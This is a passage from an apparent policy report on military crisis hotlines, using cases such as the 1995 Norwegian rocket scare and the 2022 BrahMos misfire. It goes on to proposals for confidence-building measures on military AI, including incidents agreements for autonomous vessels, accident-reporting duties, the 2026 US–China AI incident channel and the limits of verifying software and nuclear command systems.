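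### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had written to dozens of countries, including Russia, about the planned launch. But the information never reached Russia's radar technicians, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*.

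Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia saw what looked like a four-stage missile. Its altitude and distance resembled those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched nuclear missile (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)*, 2022). They reported a possible attack. The warning reportedly reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase he would use to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes, Russian officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Analysts still disagree about how close Russia came to launching.

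Norway sent Russia a warning, but the routing failed. No Russian official had refused to receive the warning, and none is known to have doubted it. According to Nuclear Museum, an American history site, the most likely cause was a bureaucratic error. A clerk may have left the letter in a tray, or officials may have read it as another routine notice from a site that had launched hundreds of smaller rockets and missed that this one would be much bigger.

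The 1988 launch agreement did not help with the Norwegian launch, since it covers only American and Russian ballistic missiles. A duty officer at a risk reduction centre might have spotted the problem, but the centre's message would still have had to reach the radar crews. A simple remedy would be for the officer commanding the radar shift to confirm receipt of every notice. With that rule in place, Norway could have delayed the launch if no confirmation arrived.

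The incident encouraged the United States and Russia to seek wider exchanges of launch information. Those efforts led to plans for the joint centre, which they never built.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing, 2001 and 2023

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed in China, which held its crew. President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach President Jiang Zemin and failed, according to an expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. We found no other source for this number. The two presidents had had a hotline for three years, so a lack of equipment was not the problem. The two governments negotiated the crew's release through diplomats.

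The defence telephone link of 2008 did not solve the problem. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, recalled that nobody in Beijing picked up the phone. Military officials from the two sides did not speak until about 24 hours later, according to *It just rang*, an Associated Press story carried by The Standard.

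On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin requested a call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. This time the request clearly arrived, but Wei declined it. His ministry said five days later that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

The Chinese system partly explains the silence, because political leaders make decisions slowly and collectively and do not let generals negotiate with a foreign rival on their own. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 link for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff accepted test calls and holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders, but nothing happened.

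Chinese leaders also suspect that the United States wants hotlines so it can act provocatively and then talk its way out of the consequences. Alberque and colleagues add that Beijing fears risk-reduction measures would encourage the United States to take more risks near China. This reasoning has some merit, since American commanders may send more patrols if they know that a phone call can contain any collision. But a collision can happen even when neither side has taken unusual risks, and it is harder to explain if the two sides aren't talking.

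The refusal in 2023 did limited harm because the balloon was already in the sea and had carried no crew. An unanswered call would be much more dangerous while aircraft were still fighting.

Contacts have improved since then. In November 2025 the two defence ministers agreed to set up military channels to calm potential crises (Pritchett, 2025, *US, China agree to open direct military hotline after Xi-Trump summit*). Officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 for a working group on maritime safety, and the Chinese navy described the exchange as "candid and constructive" (Jiang, 2026, *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication*). Searches found no record of a serious crisis call since those meetings, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would answer one.

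### An Indian missile lands in Pakistan, 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before it crashed. It damaged property but killed nobody. Kadidal (2022) reported in the defence publication Janes that an Indian inquiry found three air force officers had departed from standard procedures, and that the air force dismissed them.

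India did not use the direct line between the two armies to warn Pakistan. Unnamed officials cited by BNN Bloomberg (2022) said Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. A Pakistani military spokesman described the intrusion publicly on 10 March. India acknowledged the accident only about 48 hours after the launch.

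The 2005 agreement did not cover the BrahMos. The two governments limited it to ballistic missiles, which they had thought of as mainly nuclear weapons, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*. Indian analysts describe the BrahMos as non-nuclear, but an unnamed Pakistani official called it nuclear-capable. A radar crew has only minutes to decide whether an incoming BrahMos could be carrying a nuclear warhead.

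Adding cruise missiles to the agreement would close that gap, but it would not have prevented this scare, because nobody can give 72 hours' notice of an accident. Pakistan needed India to call within minutes of the launch and say what the missile was, where it was heading and that the launch was a mistake. A 2007 agreement between the two countries covers accidents related to nuclear weapons, but it does not clearly apply to a missile that India considers conventional. CASS, a Pakistani think tank, argues that the two countries should be able to inform each other of an accidental launch before either responds.

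India's unwillingness to call was therefore at least as serious as the narrow scope. Its officers may have feared that an early admission would embarrass the government, or they may not have known at once what had happened. Searches found no official explanation for the delay. The delay also damaged trust. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation, and some Pakistani leaders still believe that India fired the missile deliberately.

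Pakistan's caution prevented a worse outcome. The Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* notes that tension between the two countries was fairly low when the missile was fired. If it had arrived during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistani officers would have had little reason to suspect an accident.

### The military hotline in May 2025

India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their directors general of military operations since about 1971. These senior generals run day-to-day operations, so they can order their troops to stop firing. In February 2021 they announced a renewed ceasefire along the line that divides Kashmir, and firing there fell sharply, according to Nukta.

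On 7 May 2025, after a deadly attack on tourists in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan. The two countries then attacked each other's military bases with missiles and drones for four days. Their hotline did not prevent the war or stop it from spreading.

The hotline did help to end the fighting. On 10 May the Pakistani director general called his Indian counterpart at 15:35 Indian time. They agreed to stop all military action on land, in the air and at sea from 17:00, according to a statement by India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, carried by Dawn. That gave the two armies 85 minutes to pass the order to their units.

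The decision to stop fighting came at least partly from elsewhere. The American secretary of state and vice-president had spent two days talking to leaders on both sides, according to Michigan Public (2025). Each government later insisted that the other had asked for the ceasefire. Outsiders can't tell whether the generals would have spoken that afternoon without American pressure. Still, the two generals could give orders to the Indian and Pakistani armies, which foreign mediators could not, and they already knew how to reach each other.

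Within hours of the agreement, people in Indian-held Kashmir heard explosions, and India accused Pakistan of a violation. On 11 May the Indian army sent a hotline message to protest and to threaten a fierce response if it happened again, according to The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). The generals spoke again on 12 May, and the ceasefire held. As in 1967, a hotline carried a threat, but this one came with a clear statement of what India wanted and a fixed time for the next conversation.

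### What these tools have that the AI declarations lack

The table compares five of these tools with the Political Declaration.

| Tool | Who makes contact | What they must do | Regular review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | The two leaders | No duty to call or answer | Hourly technical tests |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Naval attachés | Follow listed rules; give three to five days' notice of hazards | Annual meeting of the navies |
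| US–Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | The two risk reduction centres | Give 24 hours' notice, with date, launch area and impact area | Consultations on how it is working |
| India–Pakistan launch agreement, 2005 | Foreign ministries and embassies | Give 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests | Part of wider talks, when these take place |
| US–China defence telephone link, 2008 | Defence ministries | Respond to a request, normally within 48 hours | Meetings on its use, often suspended |
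| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nobody named | Take "appropriate" steps in one's own forces | Annual meetings planned; one known |

Under the naval agreement, an officer who had a near-collision in 1980 knew whom to tell and when the other navy would have to discuss it. The Political Declaration specifies neither for an officer whose uncrewed boat goes missing today. Both sides could also see that they benefited from the naval agreement, because harassment became rarer. If a country tested its targeting software more carefully, its rivals would see no such benefit.

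The record suggests that legal force is not the main reason the better-specified tools have succeeded, although most of them are binding agreements. India and Pakistan have a formal agreement with exact deadlines, and each accuses the other of ignoring it. Navies have followed the 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea relatively successfully, according to Alberque and colleagues, even though it is not binding. The code gives captains a standard set of signals, which is useful to both ships whatever their governments think of each other.

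Even when an agreement sets exact procedures, a state that follows them gets little in return if its main rivals do not. The Hague Code of Conduct, a non-binding text from 2002, asks more than 140 states to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and it names the information to send. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but suspended them in 2008, complaining partly that the United States was not complying. The United States began sending its own in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume. China, Pakistan and North Korea have never joined.

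### Do they work only when both sides want restraint?

Miller quotes a study of nuclear risks that found hotlines "only work if both sides trust the person on the other end" to want the crisis resolved. If that is right, the governments that most need a hotline are the least likely to use it well. A preference for restraint could explain both why the United States and the Soviet Union signed the naval agreement and why incidents fell. Pedrozo credits that agreement with success but opposed a similar one with China. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* summarises his reasons, including that China had a record of broken promises and intimidation at sea.

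Chinese behaviour supports the objection. Alberque and colleagues argue that Beijing deliberately keeps encounters in disputed waters risky in order to deter American ships. If they are right, Beijing has little reason to use a hotline to ease American fears.

But wanting restraint does not by itself prevent an accident. As far as anyone knows, neither Russia nor Norway wanted a confrontation in 1995, and India did not mean to attack Pakistan in 2022. In both cases, a government that did not want war came closer to one because it lacked a message the other could have delivered in a few minutes. Better routing of messages would have helped in 1995, and a duty to call would have helped in 2022.

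Hotlines and incident agreements can work even when the two sides are on bad terms. American and Soviet naval officers met five months after the invasion of Afghanistan, Russia kept announcing missile tests while it fought Ukraine, which the United States was arming, and the Indian and Pakistani generals arranged their ceasefire during the fighting. Winkler argues that the negotiators of the naval agreement had such times in mind, when a captain's mistake could look like an act of war. These governments did not generally trust each other and shared only a wish to avoid a war that neither side had chosen.

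A government's willingness to communicate can also vary by subject. On 25 September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980. It warned several countries beforehand, reportedly including the United States, although it has no agreement with Washington to give notice of launches and had refused a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin the year before. An unannounced missile might have looked like an attack, and China had nothing to gain from that risk.

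## How could AI norms be tied to crisis management, and could they be checked?

The most developed proposals would extend existing naval rules for avoiding collisions and misunderstandings to autonomous vehicles. Searches found no agreement between states that does this. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but in mid-November they were still developing it, and neither had said it would cover military accidents. Outsiders can check whether a vessel keeps its distance or an officer answers the phone, but they can hardly check what the vessel's software does or how a rival uses AI in nuclear command.

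### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collects about a dozen possible measures for further study without recommending any particular one. Michael Horowitz, who later sat on the Global Commission, wrote it with Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09.

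Horowitz and Scharre's most detailed idea is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet foreign forces, and would share information about deployments in disputed areas. Their armed forces would consult each other about anything unexpected, possibly over a hotline during an incident. Horowitz and Scharre think that the agreement could work without legal force, but that states should write it down so everyone knows what to expect.

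They also draw on prize law, the old European rules about which ships a captain could attack or seize in wartime and how he had to treat their crews. A captain months from home could not ask for instructions, so governments had to settle the rules before he sailed. An autonomous vessel that has lost its radio link is in a similar position, but it cannot use common sense, as a captain could, when the rules do not fit.

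Ideally, a state that broke the rules would hurt itself. An army that kills soldiers who surrender, for example, gives the enemy a reason to fight to the death. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that autonomous systems might fire only after someone had fired on them. If every state adopted this rule, two autonomous vessels could meet without either starting a fight. A state could also announce the rule without waiting for others to do so. But the rule depends on the software recognising attacks correctly. If two vessels each mistook a flare for a shot, they would start a battle that neither navy had ordered.

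Prize law also broke down in the First World War, because submarines could not obey it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. Rules for autonomous vessels would come under the same pressure if a navy found that obeying them made its vessels useless for following submarines.

At least one Chinese officer, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo, has argued for similar confidence-building measures between China and the United States, including on military AI. His 2020 article used the 1972 agreement as an example. The Chinese government had earlier refused to copy that agreement, so the article is evidence of interest among some officers rather than of official policy.

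The idea still lacks detail, partly because few people have worked on it. Founders Pledge, the charity that produced *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an incidents agreement was feasible. At the end of a workshop held under the grant, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before.

Horowitz returned to confidence-building measures in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He argues that psychology and organisational habits will affect nuclear risk more than the technology itself. He also expects states that are confident they could retaliate after an attack to have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear matters. If he is right, a rule that kept autonomous vessels away from missile submarines could do more good than its modest scope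 suggests, because it would protect that confidence.

### Limits on autonomous platforms near nuclear forces

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states could close some areas to autonomous systems, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes and disputed waters. States could apply the same idea to nuclear forces, for example by agreeing to keep autonomous vessels at least 50 nautical miles from the entrance to any missile submarine base. The locations of these bases are generally known, so declaring the zones would reveal little.

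Submarines on patrol are much harder to protect in this way. A navy that asked its rival to stay out of a patrol area would be telling the rival where to search. It could name several very large areas and leave most of them empty, but its rival would be reluctant to give up so much ocean. There is also a political obstacle. The two authors point out that incidents are most likely in disputed areas, and a government may worry that keeping its vessels out of one would weaken its claim.

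Another measure is to mark autonomous systems with lights, paint, flags or radio signals. A frigate captain who knew that nobody aboard a vessel could hear his warnings might try something else before opening fire. But an operator may switch a vessel between remote and autonomous control during the same day, so a fixed mark would sometimes be wrong. States might also mark vessels falsely. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal the other side trusts but misunderstands could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

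They also discuss a ban on uncrewed submarines, bombers and other reusable platforms that carry nuclear weapons. The ban would not cover missiles or torpedoes, which travel only one way. With a crew on board, people can physically prevent a launch even if an intruder has taken over the software. As far as the authors knew in 2021, no state deployed such uncrewed platforms, so states would have given up little. The hardest case may be Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed undersea vehicle that was reportedly under development, because the ban would not apply to it if it travels one way, like a torpedo.

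### A duty to report accidents

The United States and Russia already have an agreement that could cover some AI failures. In 1971, Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty applies whatever the cause, so it would apply if an intruder had corrupted the warning software.

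That agreement does not clearly cover an uncrewed boat that strays near a submarine. It also leaves each government to judge whether an event could lead to nuclear war, and an embarrassed government might decide that it could not. A new rule with a simpler trigger might, for example, require a navy to report any autonomous vessel that had been out of contact for an hour within 200 nautical miles of the other side's coast.

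The two countries' risk reduction centres could carry these reports, since their staff already exchange urgent notices in an agreed format. A useful report would fit on one page and give the vessel's last position and heading, whether it was armed, whether anyone could still control it, and how its owner was responding. It would not have to explain the fault, which an enemy might exploit. The United States and China have no such centres, so they would have to create them or use another channel.

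### Fail-safe reviews and shared tests

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear forces and command systems for faults that could lead to a mistaken or unauthorised launch. A commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, conducted one for the United States in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has urged every nuclear-armed state to conduct its own review.

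Reviewers looking at AI could list every point where software filters, ranks or summarises information before an officer sees it. They could then switch the software off during an exercise and test whether officers can still assess a warning from the original data. They should also check whether two supposedly independent sensors depend on the same program.

A state can conduct such a review without showing secrets to foreigners, and it benefits from fixing its own faults even if its rivals do nothing. But rivals learn very little from the review. Even if a government published the reviewers' names and the date they finished, outsiders would not know whether it had acted on the findings.

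Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states could publish how they test military AI without publishing the results, or agree on common testing standards. They admit that nobody could verify or enforce the standards. They also warn that a state that helped a rival test its AI properly might end up facing better weapons.

Whether a state benefits when a rival's software works well depends on what the software is for. The United States is safer if Russia's missile-warning software works well, because a false alarm in Russia could kill Americans, but it is probably less safe if Russia's submarine-tracking software works well. States should therefore find it easier to share test methods for warning systems than for targeting or tracking.

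### The US–China channel of 2026

American officials had already tried to arrange an AI channel with China under President Biden. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally regarded American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap".

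The idea resurfaced in May 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed the US and Chinese governments with its ability to break into computer systems. After President Trump visited Beijing that month, China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

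The two governments announced the channel during Xi's visit to the United States later that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
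| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military or nuclear matters | Not mentioned in the passage | Not mentioned in the passage |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", so the difference in names probably does not affect the scope. The announcement left the scope open, which is a larger problem. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

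In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the United States and China were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as covering incidents with each country's superintelligence models, so it might not cover a navy boat that lost its way because of ordinary navigation software.

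Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also thought mainly of civilian accidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one reason to use the channel. He said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Only Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, raised nuclear command, saying that news of an incident affecting it should quickly reach both leaders.

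It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Searches found no report of a separate session of the dialogue that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

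Bessent also told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported. If he is right, this covers conventional as well as nuclear force, unlike the statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Nobody has defined "major", and the Chinese account mentions only human control of AI in general, so an American officer could hardly quote the agreement to a Chinese one.

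China, Russia and the United States also agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI, and the governments' AI channel has no stated nuclear role. The simplest way to connect the two would be to put accidents with military AI on the agenda of the nuclear talks. Xi might accept this, since at the same meeting he called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

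The choice of ministries matters too. The dialogue grew out of trade talks between the US Treasury and China's economic officials. If they also ran the incident channel, a warning about a stray boat would have to pass through at least two civilian offices to get from one navy to the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

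### A hypothetical crisis: the stray vessel

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. In one hypothetical scenario, countries A and B, both nuclear-armed, are in a crisis over an island, but nobody has fired. B has one missile submarine at sea, and its admirals fear that A wants to find it. A has an uncrewed, unarmed surface vessel in the region to watch shipping. Both governments have endorsed the Political Declaration and the A Coruña text, but they have no agreement on incidents.

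- **Hour 0.** The vessel loses its satellite link. Its software should take it home, but a fault in its position data sends it towards the submarine's patrol area. A's operators have seen many short outages and wait.
- **Hour 1.** A patrol aircraft from B spots the vessel 60 nautical miles from the patrol area, approaching at 15 knots. It will arrive in four hours.
- **Hour 2.** A's operators report the loss to fleet headquarters. The staff there cannot switch the vessel off without a link, and no rule tells them to inform B.
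- **Hour 3.** B's aircraft calls the vessel by radio and gets no answer. B's foreign ministry summons A's ambassador, who knows nothing about it.
- **Hour 4.** B orders its submarine to leave quickly, which makes it noisier and easier to find. B also puts its coastal missiles on alert. A's satellites detect the alert, and A raises its own.
- **Hour 5.** B sinks the vessel at the edge of the patrol area. A's president hears that B has attacked her navy before anyone tells her that the vessel was lost.
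- **Hour 6.** A's ambassador delivers an explanation about a malfunction. B's leaders see no reason to believe it, because A had said nothing for six hours.

State A could have kept every commitment in both texts. Its engineers may have tested the vessel properly and its operators may have been well trained. The A Coruña text encourages states to consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, but States A and B had not made any.

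Now suppose that A and B have three more tools. Under an incidents agreement, a vessel that loses its link for 30 minutes must stop, show an agreed pattern of lights and broadcast its position. A duty to notify requires the vessel's owner to report the lost link within an hour. Naval officers in both capitals staff a communication channel day and night.

- **Hour 0.** The link fails as before. Half an hour later the lights and the broadcast come on, but the same fault keeps the engine running.
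- **Hour 1.** A's duty officer reports the vessel's last position and heading, and adds that it is unarmed and out of control. B's duty officer reads the message back and sends it to the fleet and the patrol aircraft.
- **Hour 2.** The aircraft finds the vessel and recognises the lights. B gives A the vessel's position and asks A to stop it. B does not have to mention a submarine, because it would make the same request anywhere near its coast.
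- **Hour 3.** A tries a backup radio and fails. It tells B that it cannot stop the vessel, gives B permission to disable it, and promises to keep its own warships away.
- **Hour 4.** A frigate from B fouls the vessel's propeller with a line, 15 miles short of the patrol area.
- **Hour 5.** B's frigate tows the vessel away. The submarine has not had to move, and A's president has known about the fault since the first report.

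A channel's speed matters as much as its existence. On the telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries, the other side may take 48 hours to respond. With a link like that, A's permission could have arrived almost two days too late. B also needed the luck of having a ship close enough to reach the vessel in time.

### When the malfunction is a lie

A could also have sent the vessel deliberately to find the submarine. A's duty officer would send the same report at hour 1, and the vessel would show the same lights. At hour 3 A would say that it had lost control and ask B not to damage an unarmed vessel. If B waited, A would gain several hours of sonar recordings, which the vessel could send home over a hidden link. The agreement would then have protected a spying mission that B might otherwise have ended sooner by sinking the vessel.

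Some invented numbers give an idea of how little the report proves. Suppose B's officers think at first that there is a 70% chance of a real fault. A navy with a real fault would always report it, while a navy that was lying would send the same report 80% of the time. After receiving the report, B should put the chance of a real fault at:

(0.7 × 1) ÷ (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 74%

The report has barely changed B's estimate, because a liar would probably have sent it too.

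Permission to disable the vessel is better evidence, because a liar would lose the vessel and probably the recordings. If an honest navy always gave permission and a dishonest one gave it 20% of the time, the estimated probability that A was honest would rise to about 92%. An incidents agreement could therefore require an owner who cannot stop a vessel to let the other side stop it. Honest navies would dislike this rule, since B's engineers could study the captured sonar and software. If A refused, B would know that it no longer had to wait, though the refusal would not prove that A was lying.

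An annual review, like the one American and Soviet naval officers held, could also expose repeated lies. Suppose A reports six malfunctions in a year, and its vessels spend 5% of their time near B's submarine bases. If faults happened at random, the chance that two or more of the six would occur there is about 3%. If that many did, B's officers could reasonably demand an explanation, although A might reply that B's own jamming around the bases had caused the faults. A might also need only one deception, and the review would come too late to help during the first.

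Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that states can lie more easily when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and more easily still when there are no rules they can be accused of breaking. An agreement would at least supply those rules, so B could point to a breach instead of proving what A's admirals intended.

### Why inspectors cannot count software like missiles

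Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to each other's bases. Each missile had its own identification number, and inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. They needed only the count, so the warheads could stay covered, and each side could prove its number without revealing how its weapons worked.

Covers would not work for AI, because they would hide the design that inspectors need to check. Two identical vessels may run different programs, one that avoids foreign submarines and another that follows them. Engineers can copy a program in seconds, store it anywhere and install a different one after the inspectors leave. Even full access to a neural network would not be enough, because nobody can reliably predict from the billions of numbers inside it how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Inspectors would have to test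 it, and the owner would have to trust them with what they learned about the weapon's weaknesses.

Cryptography could solve a small part of the problem. A could calculate a short digital fingerprint of the vessel's program and give it to B before the vessel sailed. Any change to the program would change the fingerprint. After an accident, A could show the program to a neutral engineer, who could confirm that it matched the fingerprint and look for the alleged fault. But the engineer would also have to be sure that the vessel had been running that program, and A might have planted the fault before calculating the fingerprint.

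### Why nuclear-armed states would refuse inspection of NC3

Inspecting NC3 would be much more dangerous. Foreign experts who learned how warning software recognises a missile would also learn how to imitate a launch or hide a real one. If they watched officers handle a drill, they might discover how long a decision takes and which communication link everyone depends on. An enemy could use this information to plan an attack on the command system, so the inspected state might fear a surprise attack more than before, which would make a hasty launch more likely.

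Inspectors also could not be sure that a state kept humans in control. A government could show them an officer who checks each warning by hand, then tell the officer to accept the computer's answer in a real crisis. It could keep an automatic launch system in another building. Inspectors would need access to everything to rule this out, and no nuclear-armed state would allow that.

Horowitz and Scharre argue that verification may matter less here than elsewhere. If the United States wants to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons for its own safety, it can do so whether or not it can verify that Russia does the same. They also think that cheating by another state would do the United States fairly little harm, because states would mostly commit only to what they already intended to do.

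That is a good answer for the state making the promise, but it is less reassuring for its neighbours, because a country that secretly automated its retaliation after promising not to could still start a war through a software fault. The two authors also mention that a leader who is sure of automatic retaliation may feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning, so a successful ban could make some leaders hastier.

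### What outsiders can still observe

Horowitz and Scharre note that other states can see how an autonomous vehicle behaves even without seeing its code. A patrol aircraft can measure how close a vessel came, and radar operators can record whether it stopped when it should have. Both sides would have their own records if they disagreed later. Observation is easiest on the surface and in the air, whereas an underwater vehicle could follow a submarine unnoticed for days.

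Published doctrine is easy to find but is weak evidence of what a government does. If a government publishes a rule that two officers must confirm every missile warning, foreign diplomats can ask about that specific rule, but the government may not follow it. Budgets, purchasing notices and job advertisements can help outsiders judge whether it does. If the government cut most of the posts in its warning centres after buying new software, outsiders would have reason to doubt that officers were still checking the warnings.

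Exercises are a little more informative. States sometimes invite foreign observers to conventional exercises, where the observers could watch a crew lose contact with a vessel and follow the reporting procedure. A government can rehearse such a display, but the rehearsal gives the crew useful practice. For nuclear exercises, other states would have to rely on their intelligence agencies, which rarely publish what they find.

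The table grades the proposals by whether another state would notice a breach. The grades are judgements for a state with good satellites, aircraft and intelligence services, and small states would miss many more breaches.

| Proposal | What another state could see | What it could miss | Would it notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of behaviour for autonomous vehicles | Distance, speed, lights, shots fired | Whether the breach was deliberate | Usually on the surface and in the air; seldom under water |
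| Marking of autonomous vehicles | Missing lights or signals | False ones | Sometimes |
| Closed areas around submarine bases | Surface vessels and aircraft inside them | Underwater vehicles | Usually on the surface |
| Duty to report accidents | No report after a visible accident | Accidents inside a command centre or under water | Sometimes |
| Staffed channel | An unanswered call | Whether the officer tells the truth | Almost always |
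| Ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms | A new type of submarine or bomber | Whether it carries nuclear weapons or a crew | Sometimes |
| Shared testing standards | Whether a state publishes its procedures | Whether engineers follow them | Rarely |
| Fail-safe reviews | An announcement that reviewers have finished | The findings and any repairs | Rarely, beyond a review that never took place |
| Human control over nuclear launch | Published rules; perhaps traces in intelligence | An automatic system kept secret | Rarely before it was too late |
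| US–Chinese understanding on "major military actions" | Statements by officials | Nearly everything, as there is no agreed text | Almost never |

The US–China incident channel would count as a staffed channel in this table if the two governments finished it and put officers on duty at both ends. Either side could then test it at no risk by calling every day at an unannounced hour and recording how long the other took to answer. Routine test calls on the 2008 defence link proved little, so the governments could make these tests harder by including invented accidents, such as a vessel adrift near a naval base, and asking the officer who answers for a decision within the hour.
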